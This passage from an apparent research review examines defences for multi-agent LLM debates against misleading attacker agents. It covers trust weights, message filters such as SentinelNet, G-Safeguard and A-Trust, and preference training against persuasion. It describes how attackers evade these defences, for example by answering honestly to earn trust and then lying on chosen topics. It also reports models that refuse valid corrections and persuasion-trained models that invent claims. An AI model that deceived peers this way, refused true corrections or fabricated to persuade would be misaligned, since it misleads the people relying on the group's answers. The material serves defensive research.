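| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.36 |

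The warm-up protected every model against the simple attacker. Random checks alone helped four of the five but made MiniMax slightly worse, although Abedini and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across models. The comparison leaves out Gemini 3 Flash, whose agents were among the easiest to mislead in the earlier tests.

The undefended rates are lower than the study's overall averages, which are 0.35 for Qwen3-235B and 0.26 for GPT-5 mini across the attacker's three positions. Those averages include groups whose honest agents were told to be highly agreeable, whereas the researchers tested trust weights only with moderately agreeable, moderately persuasive agents to save computing time. The detailed results for such groups average 0.22 for Qwen3-235B and 0.19 for GPT-5 mini. For Ministral, however, the same calculation gives 0.67 instead of 0.49, so its baseline is uncertain.

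Trust weights seem to have worked even when the attacker was at the hub. In undefended Qwen groups of this kind, the attacker's success rate was about 0.52 at the hub and 0.07 at each of the two leaves. For the average across the three positions to fall to 0.03, the rate at the hub must have dropped to roughly 0.1 or less. The leaves had no other neighbour, so they probably responded to the hub's low score by keeping their own answers.

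### Why frozen trust can be worse than none

Suppose an honest agent in a fully connected group of six hears from four honest peers and a patient attacker. It sees four agents contradicting one. Adding trust weights might put a weight of 1.0 next to the attacker's message and 0.64 next to each of the others.

Adding up these weights would still favour the honest side, by 2.56 to 1. The attacker would win the count only if the four peers' weights added up to less than 1, which would require their average accuracy to be about 50% or lower. But the instructions tell agents to let the highest-ranked members dominate their decision, and the results suggest that they did. With gpt-oss-120b, an average success rate of 0.95 over three positions means that even an attacker at a leaf must have reached about 0.85, compared with 0.09 for the undefended groups. Having a program calculate the weighted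 vote might therefore be safer than asking agents to defer to the most trusted member.

The frozen score also never falls, however often the attacker is wrong afterwards. Random checks correct this, but slowly. In the calculation above, the attacker's score takes three checks, or about 15 questions, to fall below that of an honest agent that started at 0.64. Some of the remaining damage in the last column probably comes from this early period. If so, a longer test would show a lower average.

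Abedini and colleagues conclude that continuous updates eventually detect such an attacker. For Qwen3-235B and Ministral, the combined version left the group better off than no defence. The other three models were still easier to mislead than without trust weights.

The researchers call the patient attacker a worst case because it knows which questions belong to the warm-up, which a real agent would not. Hiding the warm-up offers limited protection, though, since an attacker could answer honestly for a long time after joining. To gain more influence than its peers, it would also have to outscore them. An attacker of average ability that answered honestly would earn an average weight, so the defence would not help against it but would not make the attack worse.

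### What the owner must know

The method assumes an owner that can score every agent and attach that score to the agent's messages. A company that runs all its own agents could do this, but an open network may have no owner that everyone accepts. Abedini and colleagues acknowledge that central management changes their original threat model and leave a decentralised version to future work.

The owner also needs questions with known answers, and these must look like ordinary work, or an attacker will recognise them. Such questions are easiest to find where the answer becomes known later, as with forecasts, or where a test can settle it, as with some programming tasks. They are hardest to find for matters of judgement, which are often why the agents hold a discussion.

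Finally, an attacker loses influence only if it is wrong often enough for its score to fall. Suppose an attacker lies about a single subject that makes up a tenth of all questions, and answers everything else correctly. With random checks, its weight would stay around 0.9, compared with 0.8 for an honest agent with 80% accuracy. A warm-up of ten mixed questions would have no questions on that subject about 35% of the time. Even if the warm-up included one lie, the attacker would receive a weight of 0.81, while an honest agent that got its usual eight out of ten right would receive 0.64.

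Abedini and colleagues recognise that an attacker may want to influence only specific decisions that the warm-up doesn't cover, and say that detecting such an attacker would probably require more advanced tools. They suggest that agents could estimate how stubborn their peers are by repeatedly fitting the Friedkin-Johnsen model, and then adjust their trust. That may be difficult, since Bause and colleagues found that the fitted values vary widely from question to question.

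Scoring only first answers also misses an agent that answers correctly on its own and then argues for a different answer. Such an agent would keep a perfect record in all three versions. Scoring final answers as well would expose it, but would also worsen the records of honest agents that an attacker had misled.

### Judging messages without an answer key

Other defences try to recognise bad messages or suspicious agents without knowing the answer to the question under discussion. They learn beforehand from examples in which the answers or the attackers are known.

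Feng and Pan (2025), in *SentinelNet*, train a small language model to give each message a credit score. During training, the model compares a correct answer with a misleading one to the same question and learns to score the correct one higher. It does this by minimising

−log σ(R_correct − R_misleading)

where R is the credit score and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If the correct answer scores two points higher, the penalty is 0.13, and if it scores two points lower, the penalty is 2.13. A second term compares the correct answer with a reference solution. Feng and Pan intend this to tie the scores to facts, although the formula actually rewards the model for scoring the agent's answer above the reference.

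The training debates included the attack that Amayuelas and colleagues used in 2024. In operation, a protected agent scores all messages after each round and blocks the k agents with the lowest scores for the rest of the debate. Each protected agent keeps its own block list, so an agent that one member has blocked can still send messages to others.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, look for compromised agents using both the content of messages and the pattern of communication. After each round, their system converts the agents' messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and builds a graph of who wrote to whom. A graph neural network, a model that combines information about each agent and its neighbours, then estimates how likely each agent is to be compromised. If the system flags an agent as compromised, it cuts that agent's outgoing links so that others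 no longer receive its messages.

*TopoSHIELD* (2026) describes a newer defence of this kind, which also tracks how interactions change over time and can isolate whole groups of compromised agents. It reduced toxicity by 58% on GPT-4o and kept task success above 90%. That result may not carry over to a stubborn attacker, because its messages can be polite and on topic.

A third approach examines how a language model processes a message internally. Components called attention heads determine how much weight the model gives each word. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) found that untrustworthy messages tended to draw more attention than ordinary ones, and that different faults produced different patterns. Its method, A-Trust, records the average attention of each head and feeds these figures into six simple statistical models, which estimate whether the message is false,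 illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written.

A-Trust uses a separate Llama-3.1-8B model to read the messages, so it doesn't need access to the agents' internals. If the factual score is uncertain, it uses another model with web search to check the claim. It blocks any message that exceeds the threshold for one of the six faults. It also keeps a record of each agent and removes an agent if more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 questions were faulty.

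### How well these methods detect attackers

Feng and Pan tested SentinelNet with five honest agents and three attackers. In their detailed comparison, it classified 85.9% to 92.1% of agents correctly, depending on the question set, although their abstract describes detection as close to 100% within two rounds. SentinelNet wrongly flagged 8% to 13% of honest agents and missed 9% to 14% of attackers. In the same tests, G-Safeguard classified only 68% to 73% of agents correctly, not much more than the 62.5% it would get by calling every agent honest.

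SentinelNet restored much of the groups' accuracy. Under a persuasive attack, accuracy rose from 70% to 90% by the third round. Under three kinds of attack that had not appeared in training, it recovered to between 83% and 88%, compared with 97% to 98% in groups without attackers. The checks added about 5% to the running time.

G-Safeguard looks better in its developers' tests, where it mainly kept errors from spreading. The table shows the share of agents that gave wrong or malicious answers on MMLU in a star-shaped network where some agents had instructions to spread misinformation.

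| Model | Before discussion | After three rounds, no defence | After three rounds, G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 20.8% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 15.7% | 42.6% | 20.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 20.6% | 43.2% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.7% | 45.8% | 7.3% |

Although the researchers trained the detector only on groups of GPT-4o-mini agents, it can transfer to other models. It also transferred from groups of eight to much larger ones. In a group of 65, it reduced the share of bad answers after three rounds from 50.8% to 11.5%. It was less reliable against attacks through the agents' tools. For Claude 3.5 Haiku in the star network, the share of bad answers under these attacks rose from 16.7% to 25.0% with the defence in place. Wang and colleagues point out that the system acts only after it has seen the messages, and an attacker may already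 have won some agents over by then.

A-Trust detected between 77% and 90% of malicious messages, depending on the attack, the task and the network. GPT-4o detected only 50% to 68% when asked to rate the messages directly. In one test, an attacker sent misleading messages to a fully connected group that was answering physics questions. A-Trust cut the group's error rate from 63.9% to 46.8%, close to the 42.6% that the protected group had without an attacker. But when there was no attack, A-Trust raised error rates by 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points, and the top of that range is above the two-point limit the paper reports.

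The rule for removing agents removed every attacker in these tests and no honest agents, but the attackers misbehaved persistently. Suppose an agent lies on half of the questions, and A-Trust flags 80% of its lies and 8% of its honest messages. A-Trust would then flag 44% of the agent's messages, far below the 80% needed for removal. The message filter would still block most of the lies, but the agent could keep lying indefinitely.

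### Honest agents that are alone and right

A defence that silenced every lone dissenter would have removed the correct answer from about a quarter of the two-to-one splits in *Minority Sentinel*.

This mistake is least likely with trust weights, because the owner compares each answer with the truth, not with the majority. If only one agent answers a checked question correctly, it gains trust and the others lose it. Its influence on the next question still depends on its whole record, so a usually weak agent may be overruled when it alone is right. An agent with an excellent record can overrule the majority, for the same reason that a patient attacker can.

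A-Trust doesn't count votes either, so a correct minority answer should pass if the message is clear. But A-Trust judges style as well as substance, so a correct answer in clumsy language can fail its tests for clarity or quality. A fluent wrong answer passes those tests and has to be caught by the tests for facts or logic. On questions that the group had answered correctly, A-Trust flagged 7% to 10% of messages. At that rate, five honest agents that each send three messages would lose about one of the 15.

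SentinelNet is trained to score correct answers higher, so it should also give a high score to a lone agent that is right, provided its small model can recognise the answer. That model has 3 billion parameters and scores agents with 72 billion, so it is likely to make mistakes on the hardest questions. Its input also includes a summary of the earlier discussion, which may bias its scores towards the majority's view. The blocking rule always removes the k lowest-scoring agents, even if none is malicious. With k = 1 and three rounds, a protected agent in a group with no attackers would still block at least one honest peer, and possibly three.

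G-Safeguard probably carries the greatest risk of silencing an honest dissenter. In its training debates, the agents that pushed a different answer from their neighbours were often attackers, but an honest dissenter can produce much the same pattern. During a discussion, the system has no answer key to tell the two apart. Its response is also harsher than a low trust weight. Other agents can still read a message that has a low weight and perhaps be convinced by it, but once G-Safeguard cuts an agent's outgoing links, they no longer receive that agent's corrections.

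## Training agents to resist bad arguments and accept good ones

Trust weights and filters control how much messages influence an agent or whether they reach it at all. Training changes the agent itself, so it could protect even a leaf agent that receives messages only from the attacker. But an agent trained to resist attackers may also reject corrections from honest peers. Researchers in Singapore measured both effects in a small model and found that training for resistance alone made it reject most valid corrections. Training on both good and bad arguments worked well on safety questions, but the model remained easy to mislead on factual ones.

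### How easily models give way

Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, tested whether models keep a right answer after reading an argument against it. Each model first wrote arguments of one to ten sentences for the wrong options of MMLU questions. It then answered the same questions in a fresh session. Whenever it answered correctly, the researchers showed it one of the arguments, said only that this reasoning supported another choice, and asked again.

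| Model | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% |

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are harder to persuade. That holds within the Qwen family but not across families, since Llama-3.3-70B was persuaded almost twice as often as the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

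When the models read arguments that other models had written, which model read the argument explained 76.7% of the variation in the results, while which model wrote it explained only 12.0%. A designer's choice of model for the honest agents therefore matters a great deal. All seven models also yielded more often when told that they had written the argument in an earlier session, by 7.1 percentage points on average and by 18.7 points for Qwen3.5-4B.

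These rates may be higher than in normal use, because the researchers switched off the models' reasoning modes, and Zhao and colleagues found that reasoning makes models harder to mislead. Some answers might also have changed if the researchers had simply repeated the question, as many did in tests by Hao and colleagues.

Models abandon more correct answers when the pressure lasts longer. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) used a test called DuET-PD to challenge nine models over three turns. GPT-4o at first correctly answered 55.85% of questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. After three turns of misleading persuasion, its accuracy fell to 27.32%, so it had abandoned about half of its correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 96.7% of its correct answers, close to its rate in *Who Flips?*.

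GPT-4o dates from 2024 and GPT-5.1 from late 2025, and neither study includes newer OpenAI models such as the GPT-5.6 family used in Qian's debates. GPT-5.1's lower rate might reflect progress, but the model also faced easier questions and only one argument at a time. Some newer models yield more often than their predecessors. On the safety questions in DuET-PD, Llama 3.1 abandoned 94.2% of its right answers, compared with 80.6% for Llama 3, and newer versions of Mistral and Qwen also yielded more often.

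In a group, an agent may also respond to how many of its peers disagree. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, told a model that it had earlier answered yes or no to a question, for example about green energy, and that some share of its ten peers had answered the opposite. As that share grew, the model's chance of switching its answer stayed low at first, rose steeply around a threshold and then levelled off. Gemini 1.5 Flash switched only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini switched when a minority did.

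A threshold like Gemini's would protect a fully connected group of six from a lone attacker, but it would not protect the outer agents in a star network from an attacker at the hub. However, the experiment included no arguments or correct answers, and the researchers assigned the model's earlier answer, so it shows only how models react to the number of agents on each side.

### Two errors to avoid

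An agent that never changes its mind would get a perfect score on *Who Flips?*, because the test challenges only right answers. Tan and colleagues therefore measure two errors, which they call gullibility (yielding to a false correction) and stubbornness (refusing a true one).

In DuET-PD, a model first answers a multiple-choice question. The next three messages argue for a plausible wrong option if the model was right, or for the correct option if it was wrong. Each message begins by asserting that the option it argues for is correct, and most then add an appeal, such as to evidence, logic, an expert's opinion or emotion. The researchers ask the question again after each message. The test has 1,300 knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro and 946 questions from SALAD-Bench, where the right answer is the safe one.

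On knowledge questions, GPT-4o accepted 51.1% of false corrections and rejected 14.7% of true ones. On safety questions, it accepted only 12.5% of false corrections but rejected 73.7% of true ones. Llama-3.1-8B accepted almost all corrections on knowledge questions, whether true (98.7%) or false (96.7%).

A model may accept more true corrections than false ones because it gives way when its confidence is low, even if it cannot tell them apart. It receives true corrections only on questions it got wrong, where its confidence was probably lower.

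An agent that refuses true corrections loses a benefit of working in a group. Hao and colleagues found that when at least one peer had the right answer, agents corrected their mistakes more often than they adopted new ones. Nancy Chen, who worked on DuET-PD, warns in A*STAR's *AI's peer pressure problem in persuasion* (2026) that a model that rejects valid corrections could cause disastrous decisions in law or medicine. Chen says chatbots have refused correction even about what year it is.

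### How preference training works

Tan and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains a model on pairs of replies to the same message. In each pair, one reply is preferred and the other rejected. Training adjusts the model so that the preferred reply becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, compared with the original model. It does this by minimising

−log σ(β[log(p⁺/p₀⁺) − log(p⁻/p₀⁻)])

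Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the model in training gives to the preferred and rejected replies, and p₀⁺ and p₀⁻ are the probabilities that the original model gives to the same replies. σ is the same S-shaped curve as in SentinelNet's formula, and β, which is 0.1 in this study, controls how far training can move the model from the original.

Suppose a model under pressure gives the right answer a probability of 0.2 and the attacker's answer 0.6. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the penalty is 0.69. If training changes the probabilities to 0.5 and 0.3, the ratios become 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and the penalty falls to 0.62.

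The formula has no term for truth, so the model learns whatever distinguishes the preferred replies from the rejected ones. If the preferred reply to every challenge is a refusal, the simplest rule that fits the examples is to refuse every challenge. Such training can therefore unintentionally make an honest agent stubborn.

### Training on both kinds of correction

To test this, Tan and colleagues trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B on half of the questions and kept the other half for testing. They trained the first version only to resist misleading messages. For each message, GPT-4o-mini wrote a refutation. One training pair ranked this refutation above the model's original reply, and a second ranked the correct answer above the one the model had given. This produced 24,486 examples, and the researchers added 1,124 that rewarded correct answers before any persuasion.

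The second version, Holistic DPO, used the same data plus 22,722 examples in which the preferred reply accepted a true correction. It builds on Persuasion-Balanced Training, which Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal proposed in 2024 to teach models both to resist and to accept persuasion. The researchers also tried instructing models to weigh evidence carefully, without any training. The table shows both errors after three turns, so lower figures are better.

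| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Knowledge: yields to false corrections | Knowledge: refuses true corrections | Safety: yields to false corrections | Safety: refuses true corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.7% | 1.3% | 94.2% | 28.4% |
| With instruction to be careful | 94.8% | 1.4% | 81.1% | 12.7% |
| Trained only to resist | 6.6% | 85.7% | 0.7% | 98.8% |
| Holistic DPO | 73.5% | 10.6% | 14.0% | 29.7% |

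Training only for resistance nearly stopped the model from giving in to bad arguments but made it refuse true corrections much more often. After Holistic DPO, the model was far harder to mislead on safety questions and refused true corrections about as often as before training. On knowledge questions, it still abandoned nearly three quarters of its right answers.

In the study's headline result, Holistic DPO raised accuracy on safety questions under misleading persuasion from 4.21% to 76.54%. On knowledge questions, accuracy rose only from 1.25% to 9.93%, well below the 27.32% that GPT-4o reached without special training. Part of the improvement on safety questions came from better first answers, since accuracy before any persuasion rose from 72% to 89%. Without that increase, the same resistance to persuasion would have given an accuracy of about 62%.

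A likely reason for the difference is that safe answers share features a model can learn to recognise. Knowledge questions cover subjects from law to physics, and a model can't learn from one set of examples which of two claims about a new subject is true. Llama-3.1-8B answered only 37% of these questions correctly at the start.

The advantage of balanced data is also less clear on knowledge questions than the comparison above suggests. A model trained on only a fifth of the resistance data yielded to 72.1% of false corrections and refused 7.8% of true ones, both slightly better than the figures for full Holistic DPO. With two fifths of the data, the model yielded to 24.2% of false corrections but refused 49.9% of true ones. A designer could therefore get a similar balance by stopping resistance training early, but too much of it quickly makes the model stubborn. Holistic DPO is less sensitive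 to the amount of data, because refusals increase slowly as the data grows.

### Which error costs more

Which training is better depends on how often an agent hears misleading arguments. Suppose each question comes with one persuader. A misleading persuader challenges the agent only when the agent is right, and a corrective one only when it is wrong. We can use Tan and colleagues' results to calculate each version's accuracy on knowledge questions.

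| Share of persuaders that mislead | Original | Trained only to resist | Holistic DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.2% | 45.6% | 93.4% |
| 25% | 74.7% | 42.7% | 72.5% |
| 50% | 50.2% | 39.8% | 51.7% |
| 75% | 25.7% | 36.9% | 30.8% |
| 100% | 1.3% | 34.1% | 9.9% |

The original model does best when fewer than 40% of persuaders mislead, Holistic DPO does best between 40% and about 66%, and the model trained only to resist does best above that. Real peers make honest mistakes, so the figures near the top of the table overstate how well the original model would do in practice.

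On safety questions, the model trained only to resist outperforms Holistic DPO when more than about a third of persuaders mislead. It loses little by refusing corrections because it gets 90% of these questions right on its own. Stubbornness therefore does the most harm in agents that are often wrong. Because the model gets so few questions wrong, its 98.8% rate of refusing corrections is based on only about 47 questions, probably the hardest ones.

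Tan and colleagues trained only one small model, and a single conversation partner challenged it rather than a group. Agents in a group can also consider how reliable each peer has been. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025) introduces KAIROS, a test that shows a model its peers' earlier answers before asking it a new question. According to *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), models still struggle to tell reliable peers from misleading ones on this test. That study uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach it to tell them apart. If this works, agents could judge their peers' records themselves, without an owner setting trust weights.

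### Training honest agents on attacked debates

In November 2026, Ju and colleagues at Tulane University tested a defence for groups against the trained, stubborn attacker that had cut a group's accuracy from 69% to 25%. Three honest agents based on Qwen3.5-9B debated MMLU-Pro questions with the attacker for three rounds.

To build the defence, the researchers recorded what each honest agent had read just before each of its replies in an attacked debate. They then had the same model reply to that material at least four more times. They counted a reply as consistent if it matched the agent's answer at the same point in a debate without the attacker, and as swayed otherwise. They then used DPO to train the model on 5,652 pairs, with the consistent reply preferred in each.

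This method needs no answer key. An agent learns to keep the right answers it would have given without the attacker, but it may also learn to keep some wrong ones.

| Defence | Accuracy without an attacker | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 25.4% |
| Hiding answers from less confident agents | 67.9% | 32.3% |
| Scoring filter | 68.3% | 36.8% |
| Hiding the least supported dissenting answer | 68.4% | 46.1% |
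| Training on attacked debates | 71.3% | 68.8% |

Training almost removed the effect of the attack and worked far better than the three filters. It also protected the agents from another research team's attacker, raising accuracy against it from 42.8% to 68.1%, which suggests that they had not simply learned to recognise one attacker's style.

Ju and colleagues did not retrain the attacker to overcome the new defence, so the results may overstate how effective the defence is. They also tested it only on groups of agents based on the same model, with a single attacker.

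### Do the trained agents still accept valid corrections?

Ju and colleagues don't report how often their trained agents accept or refuse valid corrections. The closest measurement is accuracy without an attacker, which rose from 68.9% to 71.3%. This rise makes it less likely that training seriously damaged ordinary debate, but it doesn't show that the agents still accept valid corrections. If honest debate corrects about as many answers as it spoils, agents that never changed their answers would be about as accurate as agents that listened.

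Either result is plausible. All the training examples came from debates in which the attacker defended a wrong answer, so the agents may have learned to distrust any peer that keeps disagreeing. But the preferred answer was not always the agent's first one. In the debate without an attacker, honest peers might already have corrected the agent, and the training would then favour the corrected answer. In Tan and colleagues' resistance training, by contrast, the preferred reply to a challenge was always a refusal.

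A direct test would replace the attacker with an equally persistent agent that has the right answer, start the trained agents with a wrong answer, and count how many switch to the right one. If they resisted the correct agent as firmly as they resist the attacker, the training would have made them stubborn too.

Stubborn listeners may also affect how other agents learn to argue. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded small Qwen models only for changing a listener's belief. After 100 training steps, models that had practised on a neutral listener used false information at a rate of 0.73, compared with almost 1 for those that had practised on a stubborn listener. In one test with stubborn listeners, invented claims rose from about one per conversation to more than six. The stubborn listeners also changed their beliefs much more by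 the end of training than at the start. If designers reward honest agents only for winning over stubborn peers, those agents may also learn to make things up.
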